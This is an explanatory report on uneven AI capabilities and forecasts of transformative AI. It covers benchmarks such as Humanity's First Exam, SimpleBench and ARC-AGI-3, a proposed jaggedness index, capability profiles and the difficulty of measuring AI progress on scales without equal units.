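# Uneven AI capabilities and forecasts of transformative AI

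## What uneven capability means and what the forecasts predict

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have strengths and weaknesses that differ markedly from those of people. Researchers call this jaggedness, or uneven capability. Because of it, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. Anyone forecasting when AI will transform the world has to decide how much the weaknesses matter, and forecasters disagree.

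Examples of both strong and weak AI performance appeared in November 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof are both correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

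This result came from months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, according to a Quanta Magazine account relayed by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Yet an earlier attempt with very little guidance had also made substantial progress on the hypothesis, which states that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a member of Anthropic's staff with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem and left every mathematical choice to the model. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that this attempt had produced a proof that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line. The best previous figure, from 2020, was about 42%.

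Four days after Alpöge's release, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test made of questions that most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies get these wrong, though few people who can follow a single page of the Riemann proof would miscount the mugs. The strongest systems now make such errors only occasionally. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, even though the researchers had built the set around questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

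### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

People noticed that computers had uneven abilities before language models such as Claude existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that engineers could fairly easily get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving had evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning over a very short time, so people see and move without noticing how hard it is.

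Chatbots have shown a similar unevenness. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, describes the leading models of a year earlier. They scored around 50% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions that are hard to answer with a web search, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a drawing crossed once or twice. Toner thought her three-year-old might be able to do the line task within a year.

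Moravec had drawn a boundary between two broad families of ability, but the experiment that gave jaggedness its name found one within a single job. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which the researchers ran in 2023 with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. They tested 758 of its consultants, about 7% of the firm's consulting staff below management. They released a working paper that September, and the journal version followed in March 2026. Each consultant first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief instruction in how to prompt it.

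About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, from listing ideas and segmenting customers to drafting a press release. The consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster, and human graders scored their work 32% higher on average on a scale of 1 to 10. (The often-quoted figure of 40% comes from the 2023 working paper.) Consultants in the lower half of the baseline test improved more (31%) than those in the upper half (11%), according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026).

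The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, which contained details that overturned the obvious reading of the spreadsheet. GPT-4 made them less accurate. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting lesson. The consultants with AI also finished sooner. Graders who did not know the correct answer rated their recommendations as more coherent, even when they had picked the wrong brand, so a reader would have had little warning of the error.

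The way the researchers chose the tasks limits what these numbers show. They tested and adjusted candidate tasks in advance until GPT-4 did well on the shoe exercise and badly on the brand case, which was the only task chosen because the model did badly on it. The experiment shows that tasks within the same job that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides of what a model can do, and that experienced people may not notice which side a task is on. It doesn't estimate how much consulting work fell on each side. The consultants also used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. As Gusev and Bernal Neira put it, a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, so a 2026 model might solve the brand case.

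The experiment measured people working with a model, but writers have since applied the word to the models themselves. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines it as a pattern of "pronounced task-dependent strengths and weaknesses relative to humans". A model's capability profile is a list of tasks or abilities with the model's level on each. The profile is jagged when its highs and lows differ markedly from the human ones. A model that was weaker than people at everything by the same proportion would not be jagged.

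Coey also explains why the same profile leads people to different outlooks. People who judge AI by its best performances see continued improvement, while those who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far makes basic mistakes somewhere. Which standard makes sense depends on the use. A mathematician who can check proofs easily needs a model to succeed only once, and a thousand failed attempts use only computing time. A company that offers a chatbot to the public may face terrible consequences from a single bad conversation.

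### What a timeline is a timeline of

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, popularized the term in 2016. The definition specifies the size of AI's effects but not the abilities needed to produce them, so it could include a set of specialized systems and would exclude a highly capable system that nobody used.

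Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary a good deal. Toner observes that over the past few years people have shifted from defining AGI as AI that can do everything a human can do to defining it as AI that can do nearly all the *cognitive* things. She adds that anyone who adopts the narrower definition already expects very uneven AI, since some industries involve mostly cognitive work and others mostly physical work.

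A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. A forecaster who names a single year is usually giving the median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened. Two forecasters can share a median and still differ greatly on the chance that the milestone arrives within two years.

Many forecasts rely on a measurement called the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in 2025. A model with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds on about half of the test tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours. The model itself may need minutes or days, and it may still fail some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

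AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research and development. Forecasters treat it separately from other work because it produces better AI, so success might bring every later milestone closer.

"When will transformative AI arrive?" contains several questions, which can have different answers because AI capabilities are uneven. One is when AI will automate AI research, which itself has stages. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate dates for two of these stages. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI.

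The word "automate" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include checking the results. Gusev and Bernal Neira encountered this problem in other sciences. They gave groups of AI agents (language models that use tools and run in a loop) a topic and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and estimated that a full review would take them months. The agents had automated the production of results, but people still had to decide which ones to trust, and that would take longer.

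AI could automate cognitive work in general before or after it automates research, so the timing of each is a separate question. Toner describes a colleague who manages her center's finances. The work involves several clumsy university portals, guidance documents that are partly out of date, and knowing whom to call for an exception. None of this is especially advanced thinking, but very little of it fits into the text a model receives. Coey imagines an AI that could reproduce Einstein's work of 1905 from what physicists knew in 1904 but still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

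The forecast date for physical work is different again. Robots can already do some materials science without help, such as mixing a powder and measuring its properties. Toner's husband, a chemist, does more improvised work. He makes a part in the machine shop, finds that it does not quite work, and makes another; on her last visit he had taped a takeout container to some of the equipment. The line between cognitive and physical work is also blurry. If a senior scientist advised him over a video call, the advice would usually count as cognitive, but it would rest on decades of handling apparatus.

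How soon AI changes the economy depends on more than its capabilities. In *The Shape of AI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who co-wrote the consultant study, gives the example of drug discovery. If AI finds promising compounds ten times faster, clinical trials still have to recruit patients, give them doses and wait, and regulators still have to read the applications. The economy might therefore lag well behind the models. It might also change enormously before robots can do most physical jobs, since transformative AI does not require AI to do everything. A forecast date is close to meaningless without a milestone, and two forecasters who seem to disagree by ten years may be predicting different events.

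### Three views of what unevenness does to the date

One view is that unevenness delays transformative AI. Mollick, who holds a version of this view, argues that a system works only as well as its worst components, so a model that is superhuman at most of a job may be unable to take it over because of the small part it cannot do. Mollick also expects sudden advances whenever an AI company fixes the weakness that was holding the rest back.

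The opposite view is that the weak spots hardly matter, because AI needs only the skills of AI research, and automated researchers can then fix the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Toner cites one of its charts as the clearest case of someone expecting jaggedness to go away. The chart labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, then continues the line to an automated AI researcher. The writer Tomas Pueyo also discounts the weak spots, but he argues that human ability stays roughly fixed while AI improves quickly, so AI will eventually pass humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. Mollick describes Pueyo's position in order to dispute it.

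Toner thinks uneven capability matters more for the order of events than for the endpoint. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it may be very disruptive soon. But she objects to skipping to the endpoint, and wants forecasters to ask which capabilities come first, how long the gaps between them last, and how intensively people can use each one when it arrives. She has long found talk of "timelines to AGI" unhelpful because people mean such different things by AGI, and prefers to ask how crazy things will get and how soon. She also thinks the order matters politically, because it affects who holds power and who feels provoked at each stage, and those people then influence what gets built next.

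## How unevenness is measured

Toner wants forecasters to ask how long each gap in AI's abilities will last, which requires a way to measure how wide the gap is. Raw benchmark scores aren't enough, because a reader also has to know how people do on the same tests. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Most people would score zero on the first test, while office workers use the skills in the second every day.

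### A jaggedness index

In January 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a common scale for unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They begin by choosing a list of tasks, which might cover cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding and writing, or the jobs for which people use AI. A cognitive list is short, at about ten to twenty categories, but a high score on it may not translate into useful work. Lists of practical skills are closer to real work but can run to thousands of entries.

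The next choice is a human comparison group, either ordinary adults or experts. The researchers use groups because individuals are uneven too. They then convert the model's score on each task into a z-score, which counts how far the model is from the human average in units of the human spread:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

A z-score of 2 puts the model above roughly 98% of the comparison group, if human scores follow a bell curve. Some scores would be enormous, since a computer can be thousands of times better than people at a narrow task. The researchers therefore clip the z-scores at a limit C, for which they suggest 3. Anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

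J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-score. J runs from 0 to C, and is 0 when a model is above or below people by the same amount on every task.

The researchers work through an example with two tasks. The first is the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high school students, whose entrants average 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. The second is ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids. People average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, and the model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, or about 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro had z-scores of 2.29 on mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, so its J is 0.91. Its profile is smoother mainly because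 it scored 75% on the puzzles, compared with 41% for the earlier model.

The example covers just two tasks, and the researchers offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. J also depends heavily on the comparison group. The mathematics baseline is contest entrants, whom the researchers treat as experts, while the puzzle baseline is people in general. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, few of whom could solve any AIME problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would reach the limit of 3 and its J would rise from 1.50 to about 2.01.

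A single baseline would remove that problem. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, has since proposed a framework for comparing the cognitive abilities of AI systems and humans. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to the systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults, then locate each system within the human distribution for each ability.

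Test ceilings also distort J. A perfect score on the AIME gives a z-score of 2.50, but a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives only 1.57, because people already do fairly well on the puzzles. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore have a J of 0.47 and look somewhat jagged. On tests with more room at the top, clipping hides unevenness instead. Once a model passes the clipping limit on every task, J is zero, even if the model is 4 standard deviations above people on one task and 40 on another. A falling J can mean that a weak skill improved, or only that the score for a strong one could no longer rise.

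J does not include the lowest score, which is its most serious omission for a forecaster. A model with z-scores of −0.18 and −2 has the same J as Gemini 3 Pro, though it is below the human average at both tasks. If a job needs both skills, the weaker one may determine whether the model can do it. Morris and colleagues recommend also tracking the floor, the general level below which a model's abilities do not fall. They think a model with a modest floor and the right peaks could transform some sectors long before it matched people at everything.

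The low point of a profile can also depend on the software around the model. Morris and colleagues compare a model on its own with people who have no tools. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later set of interactive puzzles, when the evaluator ARC Prize ran it in its standard setup, and 99.9% when the setup carried the model's reasoning over from one request to the next. The same model therefore has a moderate weakness or almost none, depending on software that may take days to write.

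### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known full profile. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these skills into ten abilities, worth ten points each, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results.

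| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score doubled in two years, but the scores for three of the ten abilities did not change. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from about 2.7 to 3.1, so by this measure OpenAI's models became slightly more uneven as they improved. The two Gemini models became more even on their two tasks. Neither result is strong evidence about AI in general, because a different list of tasks could reverse it.

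The most striking entry is the zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience, such as a formatting rule that a team agreed on earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero here and still be badly impaired by a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total. They chose to weight the abilities equally, and people judge whether a model can do the described tasks, so another grader might arrive at somewhat different scores.

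They also worry that people will mistake workarounds for abilities and misjudge when AGI will arrive. A model that can read a whole codebase at once may seem to remember a project when it is rereading everything each time. The researchers consider this expensive and doubt it will work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That is a fair objection if the milestone is human-like cognition. Someone forecasting economic effects would care less about how the model does the work, provided the workaround is cheap and reliable enough.

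The table is more than a year old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. The AGI Society's review the next month found that GPT-6 Astra had not been directly tested on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The zero for memory is GPT-5's score, and it can't be assumed to apply to the models of December 2026 without a new test.

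Newer profiles use different lists of abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for several systems. The strongest included language, social cognition and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings). The weakest included planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things continue to exist when hidden). The systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), the best model outscored all three human comparison groups on nine of the 13 cognitive functions tested, but frontier models still trailed people in metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and self-awareness. These lists overlap too little with the ten abilities to show which of GPT-5's gaps have closed.

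### From a profile to one number

To show a trend over several years, people usually combine a model's scores on different benchmarks into a capabilities index. One reason is that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Few models have been tested on all 41, so Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models tested on several. If models that do well on one benchmark mostly fail another, the second is harder. Models that do well on harder benchmarks get a higher index value.

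The method is a version of item response theory, which psychologists use to infer a hidden trait from test answers. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the formula:

expected score = σ( α × (C − D) )

C is the model's capability (not the clipping limit), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model with capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model two units higher should score 88%, and a model one unit lower 27%. A computer then finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once.

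How steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability depends on how the benchmark was built. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models, but only within a narrow range of capability. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a broader range less precisely.

Epoch puts the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at about 146 on this scale and Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 155. A reader can't tell from those two scores whether the gain came from mathematics, visual puzzles or something else.

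Compressing benchmark scores into a single number loses less information when the scores rise and fall together across models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare in pairs, and all 28 pairs correlated positively, at 0.82 on average, where 1 is the maximum. The paper also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, a single combination captured 90% of the variation. The equivalent figure in human intelligence testing is typically 40% to 60%.

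Part of that agreement comes from later models being better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The share also varied by period. On four benchmarks, one combination of scores captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second dimension of ability.

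These figures describe differences between models, whereas unevenness is a difference between a model and people, so they don't show that AI is even. If every model were superb at algebra and poor at counting coffee mugs, and each new release were a little better at both, the two scores would correlate almost perfectly and one number would rank the models correctly, but every model would still be very uneven by human standards. The workplace profiles come close to this pattern, since they have the same shape at different levels. Krakauer's five tests also consist entirely of written questions, so his analysis leaves out most of the perception and memory skills on which GPT-5 scored badly.

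Krakauer also examined the variation in scores left over after removing the common factor. In these leftovers, competition mathematics correlated with PhD-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with short programming tasks (0.53). Models that did unusually well on school arithmetic for their overall level tended to do unusually badly on the science questions (−0.80). He reads this as specialization beneath a general ability, but part of the evidence is weak. Seven of the ten correlations between leftovers were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24, but the method itself would produce nearly the same average. When a common factor weights five tests about equally, each model's five leftovers must add up to roughly zero, which gives an average correlation of about −0.25 if the leftovers are of equal size. The two clusters are more informative than the average,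 though they rest on only 19 models.

Models can rank differently even on tasks that look similar. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many distinct, sensible ideas as they could produce, once for general questions and once for scientific ones. The two sets of results correlated at 0.76, but the ranking of the models changed. OpenAI's models improved strongly on the general questions and leveled off on the scientific ones, while Anthropic's did relatively better on science. Stronger models also varied more from question to question, though some of that is expected because the count has no upper limit and a higher average leaves more room for spread.

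### Scales without equal units

Lewis raises a more basic difficulty for both J and the ECI, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

The logistic curve sets the size of a unit in the ECI. A rise from 27% to 88% counts as three units because of the curve's shape, and nothing in the models requires that shape. Lewis points out that a clipped straight line fits the benchmark data about as well. He grants that the choice of curve barely affects the overall picture, since the ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. But the choice does affect claims about the size of a particular jump or whether progress has sped up.

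Time horizons have the advantage of a real unit, minutes, but equal gains in minutes may not be equal gains in capability. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, that update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal step in difficulty. He admits that someone could still insist that ability is proportional to time, and that the data fit either view.

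Whether the gap between two skills is closing can depend on the scale used to measure it. If a model's score rises from 88% to 95% on its strong skill and from 50% to 73% on its weak one, the gap shrinks from 38 to 22 percentage points but barely changes in log-odds, from 1.99 to 1.95.

| Way of measuring the gap | Before | After | The gap has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 38 | 22 | narrowed |
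| Units on the logistic curve | about 2 | about 2 | stayed the same |
| Failure rate on the weak skill ÷ failure rate on the strong skill | 4.2 | 5.4 | widened |

All three rows describe the same four scores. A forecaster who extends past gaps in a straight line to find the year they reach zero would get a date only from the first row, because the gap never shrinks in the second row and grows in the third. The jaggedness index, J, also depends on the choice of scale, because it treats one human standard deviation in mathematics as equal to one in visual puzzles. This convention is reasonable, but a fall in J from 1.50 to 0.91 does not mean that 40% of the unevenness has gone.

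Some statements hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order, for example that one model beats another on a test, that a model has overtaken the median adult, or that a model can now do a task it used to fail. Forecasts about particular thresholds therefore depend less on the choice of scale than forecasts of how fast a gap will shrink, although predicting when a model will reach a threshold still requires an assumption about the shape of the trend.

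Lewis also worries that an index can shift toward a model's strengths. Benchmark makers design tests that separate the current leaders, and from 2024 many new tests covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began releasing models trained for those skills. In the ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onward are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. If the tests favor what the newest models do best, the index can rise faster even though the models' weaknesses haven't improved. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since the same pattern would appear if the newer tests were just better at distinguishing between models and the index had correctly allowed for it.

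Lewis does not rule out a proper scale for AI capability. Early thermometers disagreed with one another too, and physicists needed a long time and a better theory to settle on a real temperature scale. For now, he would replace general questions about AI capability with narrower ones. Someone asking whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for example, could look at incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability. He thinks economic indicators are the least bad measure of how much AI is changing the world.

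## Which easy tasks models still fail

Lewis prefers narrow questions about AI to general ones. One that has a fairly precise answer is which tasks the best models still get wrong, and how often, even though most people find them easy. The most thorough test of this so far is Humanity's First Exam, the benchmark with the coffee mugs and the neon sign.

### The ceiling and the floor

Kelly and colleagues built the exam because they think most benchmarks measure a model's ceiling. Such a benchmark gives the model one try at a hard question, or several tries with credit for any success, so the score reflects what the model can do at its best. The floor, in their sense, is what a model gets right every time, on questions that should give it no trouble. (Morris and colleagues use "floor" differently, for the lowest level in a profile of abilities.)

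The researchers started with social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. They collected 500 trial questions from these posts, public lists of failures, and elementary reasoning exams, and sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd for a model that can do advanced mathematics.

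The final exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had no web search and could not run code. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

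OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try and passed 92.4% of the families. The five leading models passed 85.8% on average. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. The researchers also calculated a ceiling score, which gives credit when a model succeeded at least once over its repeated attempts. The top five scored 100%, meaning there was no family of questions they failed every time. Even the weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues chart scored 98.5%.

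GPT-6.2 Astra answers most families almost perfectly and repeatedly makes mistakes on a few, though not every time. If it had the same 2.2% chance of error on every question, and the errors were independent, it would get 16 answers in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). Its actual pass rate is 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% is higher, though it covers the variations as well as the originals. The raters' average can't be compared with the model's 92.4%, because that score required 16 correct answers in a row and the raters' didn't. The models' mistakes surprise people partly because of which questions they get wrong. A tired person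 may miscount mugs, but someone who can prove theorems will rarely misreport the colors of five words on a sign after looking carefully.

### The effect of choosing questions that models had failed

The 544 questions overrepresent easy questions that models get wrong. In May and June 2026 Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate question four times on each of five models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The exam therefore leaves out questions that all five always answered correctly, which may be the great majority of easy questions. A model's error rate on easy questions in general is probably well below the 2% to 4% that the best five models showed on this exam.

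One wrong answer was enough for a question to be included. If each of the five models would get a certain question wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Many questions were probably included because of an occasional error, and the same five models would answer most of them correctly if asked again. Some of the apparent progress between the spring failures and the November scores would therefore be due to chance.

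Selection can also make models look better than they are. The questions target the weaknesses of spring models, so if the November models have developed new weaknesses, the exam will mostly miss them. Selection may also favor OpenAI. The panel had two models from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so the exam is less likely to test weaknesses found only in OpenAI's models. This could account for a little of OpenAI's lead, though Kelly and colleagues' published main results aren't enough to tell.

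Google DeepMind is running a competition until December 15 to find everyday questions that current models still get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). It keeps 432 of the exam's 544 questions private, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on them.

### Seeing is harder than reading

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31% of them and miscounted objects in 23%. The 73% is partly due to the exam having more image questions (316) than text questions (228). After adjusting for this, the error rate on image questions is still at least about twice the rate on text questions.

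Kelly and colleagues also found that giving a model more time to reason helped far less on images than on text. A model can check a sum by redoing it, but rereading its own description of a picture doesn't help if the description is wrong.

### Trick questions

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of more than 200 written questions about space, time, social situations and wording designed to mislead, for example by surrounding one relevant everyday fact with irrelevant arithmetic. Like those in Humanity's First Exam, its questions are fairly easy for people but were hard for the models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The human average is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro had 86.5%, according to a copy of the leaderboard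 on the website Tabbit.

The title of SimpleBench's introduction, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, dates from when people were ahead. That lead was never very certain, because the human baseline comes from nine volunteers who answered 25 questions each. The sampling error on those 225 answers is about 5 percentage points either way, and nine volunteers may not represent people in general. Models have since caught up on this test, but their three-point lead doesn't establish that they have passed people.

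The 42-point gap took two years to close, and scores rose steadily across models from several companies, which looks like general progress. Targeted training could have contributed, since model makers know what kinds of trick question the test contains, but the public scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Another easy task is saying "I don't know". The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on many subjects that a model can easily decline to answer. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets zero for declining, and total scores range from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.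 By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44, according to Artificial Analysis.

Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. That model has the highest floor on Humanity's First Exam, yet it guesses more often than it declines when it lacks the answer. The firm's most recent lists give 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

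A low hallucination rate doesn't mean a model knows much. In the September results, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that declined nearly every question it could not answer. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a total score of zero. People also bluff, but the leaderboard compares models only with each other, so it can't show whether 59% is worse than a person would do.

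Still, the rates ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models of the same season. Google didn't need a capability that OpenAI lacks to get its low rate, since OpenAI's model has the knowledge to score highest on many other tests. How readily a model guesses appears to depend on how its company trained it, and a company could change that within one or two releases.

### How three famous failures fared

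In the summer of 2024 many people noticed that chatbots said "strawberry" contains two r's. Language models receive text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so their input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. Any model that could run code could solve the problem immediately, because counting letters takes one line of Python. General progress also fixed it within months. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, reasoned at length before answering and could write the word out letter by letter. By then the question and its answer were all over the internet, so targeted training may have helped later models with "strawberry" in particular. Models still have trouble with a related skill when the letters are in a picture, as in the neon sign question.

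Models have improved more slowly at counting how often two lines cross, which Toner described as a weakness of the leading models in 2024. Two years later, the most similar group of errors in Humanity's First Exam, those about position, direction and path, caused almost a third of the wrong answers. The best models now fail on such pictures less often and get most of them right. Longer reasoning fixed letter counting but helps much less with pictures. Code can help if a program can find the lines in the image, but the model has to decide to write that program.

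The third, more recent failure is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Before the launch in spring 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and people solved every one. According to R&D World, every frontier model tested at launch scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that these later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively.

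By July 29 a system called Tycho had scored 100% on the public demonstration games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho paired a language model with software that kept one continuous record of each game and built a working model of its rules. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported GPT-6 Astra's scores on games that are not public. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own setup.

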